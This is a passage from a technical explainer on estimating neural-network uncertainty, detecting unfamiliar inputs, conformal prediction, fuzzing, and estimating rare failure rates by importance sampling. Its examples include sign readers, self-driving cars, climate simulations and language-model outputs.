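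### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights. They should agree where the training examples determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. Bayesian methods apply the same idea more formally. They start with a probability distribution over possible weights, update it using the training data, and average the predictions of the weights that remain plausible. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, they run one network many times with different units randomly switched off.

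The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. For an ensemble,

H(average prediction) = average H(each member's prediction) + disagreement

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table shows how an ensemble of ten networks responds to three signs when choosing between "stop" and "give way".

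| Sign | Members' probabilities for "stop" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but too blurred to read | All 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, members disagree | Five 99%, five 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar, members agree wrongly | All 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The split works well for the first two signs. For the last one, both estimates are low and the ensemble gives no warning.

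*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) measured how the two estimates respond to less training data and to unfamiliar images. It used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. One network estimated distances in outdoor scenes, and another labelled the pixels of street scenes. The unfamiliar images showed the insides of buildings. The columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

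| Training data | Test images | Distance: aleatoric | Distance: epistemic | Labelling: aleatoric | Labelling: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Familiar | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| All | Familiar | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| A quarter | Foreign | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Foreign | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On familiar images, more training data reduced the epistemic estimate and left the aleatoric one almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. The epistemic estimate also rose on images unlike the training data. The distance network's aleatoric estimate did not increase on those images, but the labelling network's more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal's conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images therefore holds for only one of the two networks. A network can't reliably estimate how ambiguous a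 scene is if it hasn't been trained on similar scenes.

### Whether the two estimates measure different things

In later tests, the two estimates have been hard to separate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which both gave almost the same ranking of CIFAR-10 images, with a rank correlation of at least 0.88. In the paper's own experiments, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

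Part of the overlap comes from how the estimates are calculated. Suppose four members of a five-network ensemble are certain that a sign says "stop", and the fifth gives "stop" a probability of 90%. The only doubt comes from one network differing from the others, yet the formula counts 0.094 bits as aleatoric and 0.048 as epistemic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that in an ensemble of N members, the two estimates constrain each other whenever the aleatoric one is below 1/N bits. When all the members are very confident in the same answer, the aleatoric estimate must be the larger of the two.

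Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this affects them more. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. The aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting classes left out of training. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share but did not clearly separate the two estimates.

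*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of each label's probability across the plausible weights, which avoids some theoretical faults of the entropy split. But if all the members give "stop" a probability of 99%, that variance is zero too. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) had more success by estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, and its aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity in the inputs.

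Disagreement can be useful even if it doesn't isolate one kind of uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares how well more than 20 methods tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives each method's AUROC scores, where guessing would score 50%. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images do not.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Deep ensemble | Best method |
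|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.2% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | Near | 77.7% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet | Far | 77.9% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

The best methods keep a set of plausible probability distributions for each image instead of relying only on their average, but they beat the single network by only three to five points. Hofman and colleagues also tried a measure that is zero whenever all members of the ensemble choose the same label. The members did so on most images, familiar or not, and the ensemble's score on one near test for CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 79.9%. The evidence that an image is unfamiliar therefore lies mostly in small differences in probability between networks that choose the same label.

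### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain, so no safety claim applies, but a rare European sign is inside it, and if the reader failed to learn that sign, the developers need to fill a gap in their data.

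The simplest detector uses the highest label probability, often called the softmax score, and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the label scores ℓ before the network turns them into probabilities:

energy = −log(e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

Scores of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 0, with 99.3% for the top label. The first pair has an energy of about −10 and the second about −5, so this detector treats the second input as less familiar. But the detector can fail on inputs far from the training data. If the scores in the two-sign example are x and −x, the input at x = 5 has a lower energy than a typical stop sign, so the detector treats it as more familiar.

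Other detectors measure distance in the network's feature space. The nearest-neighbour distances described earlier are one option. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features z with the average μ_c of each class:

smallest value over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within classes. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and an unrelated one has 0.5, a difference of 3 counts as 1 for the first feature and 36 for the second.

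*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set up the standard tests for these detectors. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, which contains similar kinds of object from a larger collection, and NINCO, whose images researchers checked by hand. The far sets include wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. The AUROC scores in the table are for a ResNet-50 and come from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The scores on the far sets match those in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

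| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.1% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 79.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.5% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 89.8% |
| ReAct, which limits unusually large features | 73.0% | 81.7% | 96.3% | 92.8% |

ReAct improves on the softmax score by about 8 to 10 points on the far sets but by less than 2 on the near ones. Mahalanobis distance does well on textures but worse than guessing on SSB-hard. The gap between near and far is partly a result of how Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets, since they sorted them by how hard they were for detectors.

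Newer systems show a similar gap. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), which tested eight detectors on another ImageNet network, the highest scores were 99.3% on iNaturalist and 80.6% on SSB-hard, each from a different detector. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on a model that matches images to text. The detector scored 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO. Such models train on huge numbers of web images and may have seen many objects similar to those in the tests, so these tests mainly measure whether a detector can identify objects missing from a list of labels.

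High AUROC scores can also hide many false alarms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on the label scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. Suppose a sign reader has a detector that flags 40% of unfamiliar signs and 5% of familiar ones, and one sign in every 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 signs, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

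### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Developers can give the network outliers during training and teach it to be unsure about them. This method, called outlier exposure, minimises

loss on familiar examples + α × loss on outliers

where the second loss is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the labels. This turns some unfamiliar inputs into modelled ones, but it leaves others unmodelled.

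Hein and colleagues used noise as their outliers and trained the network to have low confidence on it. As in adversarial training, they searched for the nearby noise that made the network most confident. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. But it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs showing other kinds of object, including unfamiliar animals and household objects.

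Photographs make more realistic outliers, but the same problem remains. *AOE* (2026) reports that outlier exposure, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, scored 99.9% at detecting images from Tiny ImageNet, 84.4% on house numbers and 76.7% on CIFAR-10. In the OpenOOD tests, the training outliers come from TIN-597, which shares no categories with the test images. If AOE followed that procedure, the 99.9% score may reflect a similarity in style between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

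Adding a label for "something else" has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at handling valid but unusual inputs. In another of Li's experiments, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose style or quality had changed. A sign reader trained this way might be less sure about scooter-zone signs but also worse at reading snow-covered stop signs. Zhang and colleagues test for this conflict by including altered versions of familiar objects among the images a detector should accept, and every current method performed much worse on this test.

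### What familiar data cannot settle

A detector trained only on familiar data can't be best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unfamiliar inputs have the same standard deviation but a mean of either 2 or −2, and the developers don't know which.

| Rule: treat an input as less familiar if it is… | AUROC if the mean is 2 | AUROC if the mean is −2 |
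|---|---|---|
| higher | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| lower | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| further from 0 in either direction | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The familiar data are the same in both cases, so the developers can't use them to choose a rule. The cautious third rule is never the best. Because the two distributions overlap, no rule reaches 100% even if the developers know the mean.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that under several broad conditions, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no learning procedure is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every unfamiliar distribution. It also identifies cases where this guarantee is possible because the data are restricted enough. Developers therefore have to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, whether or not they state it.

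Li and colleagues object more specifically to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. A classifier learns the features that separate its own labels, and these may not include the features that would reveal a new kind of object. They trained a network that could distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector using Mahalanobis distance identified the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

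Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may have no way to select the useful ones. Choosing the most informative feature directions for each unfamiliar test set raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one test set made detection worse on others.

Detectors based on label probabilities struggle to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good network should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested the detectors on only these photographs and unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 60%. The detectors also did little better than guessing on pictures of stripes, because the network was as confident about those as about familiar images.

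Epistemic uncertainty is also an imperfect way to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian method would settle on one set of weights and have no epistemic uncertainty left, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues saw detection get worse with more data in a small experiment with three classes. Kendall and Gal's older results show that more familiar data doesn't always weaken the signal at realistic dataset sizes. With four times as much training data, epistemic uncertainty on foreign images fell from 1.9 to 1.8 times its level on familiar images for the distance network, but rose from 5.6 to 8.7 times for the labelling network.

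A generative model, which learns how probable each input is, might seem a better tool. But whether an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The model estimates only the lower half. Li and colleagues found that models that fit the familiar data better were not reliably better detectors. Detectors have still improved. *DUO* (2026) tested one built on a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The familiar images were small ImageNet pictures, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers and textures, which are both far from ImageNet. The detector's average AUROC was 88.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier method. One earlier diffusion method had scored 20.8% on house numbers, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the ImageNet pictures.

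Li and colleagues are right that these detectors do not directly estimate whether an input comes from another distribution. Their title is harsher than the results justify, since an indirect signal can still catch many inputs that are far from the training data. Larger networks trained on more varied data also do better. With the largest model they tested, a simple classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features still had an error of just over 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar inputs close to the familiar ones. Practical detectors did worse because they had no information about which features to use.

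### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Developers need n labelled calibration examples that they did not use for training. The method works as follows:

1. For each calibration example, calculate a score that is high when the right label fits badly, such as one minus the probability the network gave it.
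2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at most q. The network does not have to be calibrated or even accurate, although a poor one will produce large prediction sets.

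If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A sign that might be "stop" (55%) or "give way" (40%) gets both labels, and a car could respond by slowing down.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets and new inputs that could have been drawn, so it doesn't apply to each kind of input separately. Hofman and colleagues measured the difference on microscope images of mouse bone that several experts had labelled. The sets contained the right label 90.0% of the time overall, but only 74.2% of the images had a set whose labels accounted for at least 90% of the experts' votes. On a collection of artificial shapes, the figures were 89.7% and 60.8%.

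A shift in the inputs can break the guarantee. Suppose snow covers 1% of the signs in the calibration photographs. A method whose prediction sets contain the right label for 91% of clear signs and none of the snowy ones still reaches 90% coverage overall. In a place where snow covers 30% of the signs, the same method with the same network would reach only 64%.

Developers who know how much more common snowy signs have become can give the snowy calibration examples more weight, provided they have some. For a scooter-zone sign, the set never contains the right label, because that label isn't one the network can choose. The set may be empty, which would be a useful warning, but an overconfident network will often return a single wrong label.

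### Language models and abstention

A language model can answer almost any question with fluent text, so its uncertainty needs a different measure. One approach, semantic entropy, is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If ten answers about a poet's birthplace divide into five for Florence, three for Siena and two for Pisa, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. If the model gives the same wrong city ten times, the entropy is zero, so the method misses the error, just as an ensemble does when its members agree on a wrong answer. The method is also slow. Hofman and colleagues needed about 10 seconds to generate 20 answers per question with a small version of Google's Gemma 4, even after speeding up the process more than sixfold.

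A model can also state its confidence or decline to answer. Whether declining pays depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. With a penalty of c = 3, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. If wrong answers carry a penalty, the model should always abstain on a question with no true answer, but it will do so only if its confidence on that question is low. Confidence that is calibrated on common questions may not be calibrated on rare ones.

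The 2026 results on obscure subjects, described earlier, are mixed. GPT-5.4 mostly omitted facts instead of inventing them, which is a useful form of abstention. GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply, so it did not abstain enough to compensate for its missing knowledge.

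## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Because a network often gives no warning on unfamiliar inputs, developers have to look for its failures before anyone relies on it. If they suspect that a particular condition, such as snow, causes failures, they can run a controlled experiment.

### Leaving one condition out

Suppose the developers of the sign reader want to know how much accuracy they would lose by having no snowy photographs. They remove every snowy photograph from the training set and train a network on the rest. For comparison, they train another network after removing the same number of photographs at random, so that the two training sets are equally large. They then test both networks on the same signs and might get these results:

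| Training photographs removed | Accuracy on clear signs | Accuracy on snowy signs |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 99% | 95% |
| All the snowy ones | 99% | 70% |

Leaving snow unmodelled lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, from 95% to 70%. The drop from 99% to 70% in the bottom row would overstate this effect, because snow makes signs harder to read even for a network trained on it. The hurricane experiment used the same design, with repeated training runs so that the result didn't depend on one lucky set of starting weights.

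The comparison fails if the condition leaks into the training data. Suppose the developers removed snowy photographs from the training data but missed near-duplicates of half the snowy test signs, and the network reads 95% of those signs correctly. Its accuracy on all the snowy test signs rises to 82.5%, and the apparent loss of accuracy from not modelling snow falls by half, to 12.5 points. Even a few overlooked photographs can matter, as Mintun's mixing test showed for noise. Starting from a network already trained on web images causes the same problem, because those images include plenty of snow. Choosing between training settings by their accuracy on the snowy test signs also causes it.

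Related conditions are harder to judge, because photographs of frosted signs may teach a network something about snow. It is fair to leave them in the training data if the developers want to know how the sign reader would cope with snow given everything else it has seen, but not if they are using snow as a stand-in for something entirely new.

Developers can repeat the experiment for fog, glare, dirt and any other condition they can name. The results show how much the drop in performance varies between known conditions. This gives some indication of how large the drop might be for an unknown condition, but it doesn't identify that condition.

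### Neuron coverage and fuzzing

Many researchers look for failures that nobody has yet identified by fuzzing, which means testing a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A fuzzer for ordinary software keeps an altered input if it makes the program run lines of code that no earlier input reached, because a bug can cause a failure only when the line containing it runs. A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so researchers needed another measure of what the tests had reached. One such measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input.

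Later measures are finer than neuron coverage. For k-multisection coverage, testers record the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data, divide it into k equal sections, and count the sections that the test inputs reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range. Suppose one neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 3 in training, k is 3, and four test images produce outputs of 0.2, 0.8, 2.5 and 3.4. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 counts this neuron as covered. The first three outputs reach two of the three sections, and the fourth counts towards boundary coverage because it is above the range.

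Surprise coverage is based on how far test inputs are from the training data in feature space, rather than on individual neurons. Testers measure this distance, for example with Mahalanobis distance, divide the range of possible values into bands, and count how many bands contain at least one test input.

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared seven such measures. Their fuzzer works as follows:

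1. Collect the test images that the network labels correctly. These are the seeds, and they form a queue.
2. Choose an image from the queue.
3. Alter it, for example by adding fog, rain or blur or by changing the brightness.
4. If the network now gives a wrong label, save the altered image as a failure.
5. If the label is still right but coverage has increased, add the altered image to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
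6. Return to the second step, up to 15,000 times.

Vekariya and colleagues call the saved images corner cases, but nothing in the procedure measures how often such images would occur in use.

The analogy with code is weak because a wrong answer from a network usually comes from many neurons acting together, all of which may also be active on images that the network classifies correctly. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which neither coverage nor surprise correlated with finding faults. The paper's own method ranks unlabelled test inputs by how likely the network is to be wrong, so that people can label the most useful ones first. It combines two signs of a likely error: features that fit a competing label nearly as well as the predicted one, and features unlike those of any training example with the predicted label. In 18 comparisons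 against 23 other methods, it ranked inputs best 14 times and second best four times.

*FuzzInsight* also suggests that the choice of coverage measure matters little. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by the distance from the centre of each class reached a k-multisection coverage of 79.8%. Fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage itself reached only 75.8%, and took six and a half days instead of about two hours. The study compared 84 combinations of seven measures, three ways of choosing seeds and four sets of images. All 84 used a coverage measure, so the comparison does not show whether guidance by coverage finds more failures than altering images at random.

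### What retraining on the failures achieves

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on the failures and tested them on altered images left out of the retraining. The gains were similar for all seven measures and averaged 77.5 percentage points.

| Images | Accuracy on altered images before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.1% | 68.6% |
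| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.4% | 85.4% |

These gains are less impressive than they look. The scores before retraining are close to zero because the fuzzer saved only images that the network got wrong. The held-back images were altered in the same ways as the retraining images, so the test measures how well the networks handle kinds of alteration they have already trained on. Geirhos's networks also did well on the alterations they were trained on but failed on others. Retraining without one kind of alteration, such as fog, and then testing on it would show whether the benefit carries over.

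Test data may also have leaked into the retraining. All the measures drew on the same pool of seeds, so many of the held-back images were probably altered copies of photographs that the network had retrained on. The seeds came from the original test set, which Vekariya and colleagues also used to check that retraining had not harmed ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by more than three points, perhaps partly because the network had trained on altered versions of the test images.

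The choice of seeds mattered much more than the coverage measure. One established method used only 10% of the available CIFAR-100 seeds and altered them repeatedly. Retraining on its failures lowered ordinary accuracy by 43 points. Another method used 99% of the seeds by limiting how often the fuzzer could return to the same one, and retraining on its failures did not cause such a drop. For developers with a limited budget, altering many different seed photographs seems more worthwhile than using a more elaborate coverage measure.

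### Searching a generative model

A fuzzer that only makes whole-image changes, such as adding fog or blur, can't put glasses on a face or move a sign to the other side of the road, but a generative model can. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image, and changing one number may change the lighting, the background or a person's expression. The set of all possible codes is called the latent space.

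Testers can apply the combinatorial counting described earlier to these numbers by dividing each one's range into bands and generating an image for every pair of bands. They can also produce rare images deliberately by choosing extreme values. If the model draws each number from a standard normal distribution, a value more than 3 away from zero occurs only 0.27% of the time. An image that is rare under the generative model may be more or less rare on the road.

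*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses a latent space to look for shortcuts. Its tool, Detect, generates an image, calculates which latent numbers most affect the tested network's score, and changes those numbers one at a time. A separate model that handles both images and text then classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the right answer. If an irrelevant change moves the score by more than a set amount, the network is relying on a shortcut. If a change is relevant, Detect keeps adjusting that number until the network's label is about to flip, which produces difficult test images.

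In one example, the network had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses. Altering the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered its confidence, and some of these changes made it miss glasses that were clearly visible. Claims that a network relies on shortcuts need to be tested this way, although the features are not fully separate. The latent space scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that each of its numbers controls exactly one feature, so a change to the glasses may also alter the shading around the eyes.

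The generative model learns from the same kind of images as the network it tests. It can combine features of those images in new ways, but it is unlikely to produce a scooter-zone sign if neither model's training data includes one.

### Steering a simulator towards a crash

For a system that acts over time, testers can search over events instead of images. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to crash a simulated self-driving car by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. Every tenth of a second, the network chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise.

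Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) made no progress on this task. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the few moments that influence whether a crash happens are hard to pick out. Feng and colleagues discarded the moments with no real chance of an imminent crash, which made up 99.3% of the data. The network learned to cause crashes much more often when it was trained on the remaining 0.7%.

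A search like this can reveal weaknesses in a few hours, but it doesn't show how much they matter. In the failures it finds, the surrounding cars may have behaved in ways no driver would, or the car being tested may have had no way to avoid hitting them. To decide whether a system is safe enough, developers also need to know how often it would fail in ordinary use.

### When every test passes

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to test on inputs drawn at random from the conditions of use. If a system fails on a share r of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

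(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nr)

This chance falls to 5% when nr is about 3. After n tests without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / n

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models that translate written requirements into a formal design language and revise their work until it passes an automatic check. All 604 cases eventually passed, which puts the failure rate below 3/604, or about 0.5%. This bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and only if the cases are independent. The cases came from four models. If they were 151 prompts given to all four, and prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the others, the number of independent tests is closer to 151 and the bound is closer to 2%.

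For serious accidents, the rule demands an enormous amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the death rate on US roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries needs only about 4 million miles without one.

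The result is an average over all the miles driven. If 1% of the 275 million miles were snowy, the fleet drove only 2.75 million miles in snow. For snow alone, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the overall bound. A developer who changes the software also has to argue that the earlier miles still count as evidence.

### Importance sampling

Testers can get by with far fewer trials if they make failures more common and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it doesn't. In importance sampling, testers draw n situations from a different distribution q, chosen to contain more failures, and calculate

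estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight p(x)/q(x) reduces the count for situations that q makes too common. On average, the estimate equals the true rate under p.

Suppose snow covers 0.1% of signs, and the sign reader misreads 10% of snowy signs but no others, so its true failure rate is 0.01%. If half the test signs are snowy, 5% of the tests fail. To correct for the extra snowy signs, each failure gets a weight of 0.1%/50%, or 0.002, and the estimate is 5% × 0.002 = 0.01%. For a typical error of 10% of the true rate, the developers would need about 1,900 signs if half were snowy, compared with about a million drawn at random.

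The method requires q to include every situation in which the system can fail. If the sign reader also failed in low sun and the testers left low sun out of q, they would never see those failures, and the estimate would be too low. A common safeguard is to draw some tests from p. If a tenth of them come from p, no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure can't dominate the result.

There is no such safeguard against a wrong p. If the developers believe that snow covers 0.1% of signs and the true figure is 1%, their estimate will be ten times too low, however many tests they run. If p assigns zero probability to scooter-zone signs, every failure on one has zero weight, so even a thousand such failures would not change the estimate.

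Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate from their search for crashes. They built p from recordings of how people drive. They then trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at selected moments, with known probabilities. In a simulation of 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million drives in normal traffic and once in 310 in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate. Reaching the required precision took 190 million drives in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the weights differ from crash to crash, which adds noise.

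Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. Across their experiments, testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic. But the distribution p described the movements of other vehicles. If it didn't include events such as a mattress on the road or a camera failure, the estimated crash rate would leave out the crashes they cause.

### Cloning the most promising simulations

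Weather forecasters can't choose what the atmosphere does, so they use a different form of importance sampling. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated how often extreme heatwaves occur in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They ran 400 simulations, each beginning in early July. At regular intervals, they copied the simulations that seemed to be heading for a heatwave at the start of August and stopped some of the others. When a simulation is split into four copies, each copy counts a quarter as much as the original, which keeps the probabilities correct.

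The difficulty is telling which simulations are promising. The usual method keeps the ones that are currently hottest, but current temperature barely predicts the temperature weeks later. This method produced no heatwaves rarer than about one in 100 years, which wrongly suggested that temperatures had an upper limit. Lancelin and colleagues instead used a fast AI weather model to forecast each simulation's temperature in early August. Their estimates, also from 400 simulations, matched those from 50,000 ordinary ones, even for heatwaves expected once in tens of thousands of years. An ordinary set of 400 was accurate only for heatwaves up to about as rare as one in 50 years.

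The method produced examples of heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. It was also more than 100 times as efficient at estimating the probability of such heatwaves in the US Midwest, but only 10 to 25 times as efficient for the rarest ones in France. The AI model was accurate enough to rank the simulations but not to replace them. When the team used it to simulate 50,000 summers directly, its results were inaccurate even for heatwaves expected once a decade.

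In this case p is PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether its extremes match those of the real world.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that answers a billion questions will give a one-in-a-million answer about a thousand times. Importance sampling is unusually well suited to estimating such probabilities for a fixed prompt, because the model calculates the probability of each answer it could give, which therefore doesn't have to be estimated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models internally to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered models, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than using the original model directly,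 and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the probability by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the prompts instead, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The failures clustered on a few values. In one problem, 82% of the errors by a small OpenAI model occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning which values caused errors and testing them more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random testing. On one problem, two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test would probably miss. They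 reported results only where they had seen enough failures, so the savings may not extend to the rarest failures.

Both studies had a clearly defined p. For prompts in general there is no obvious choice, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, constructed one. Their method turns random numbers into strings of words and word fragments, and looks for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. It proceeds in stages. If each stage keeps the worst 10% of prompts and generates similar ones, then after three stages the prompts represent the worst 0.1%. If 30% of those cross the threshold, the estimated probability is

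0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03%

Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour will happen in use. The probabilities changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently. Their method is better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

The methods so far need at least some failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to make a forecast without any. They gave each test prompt a probability P of producing the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the behaviour never appears. They converted it to a score,

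ψ = −log(−log P)

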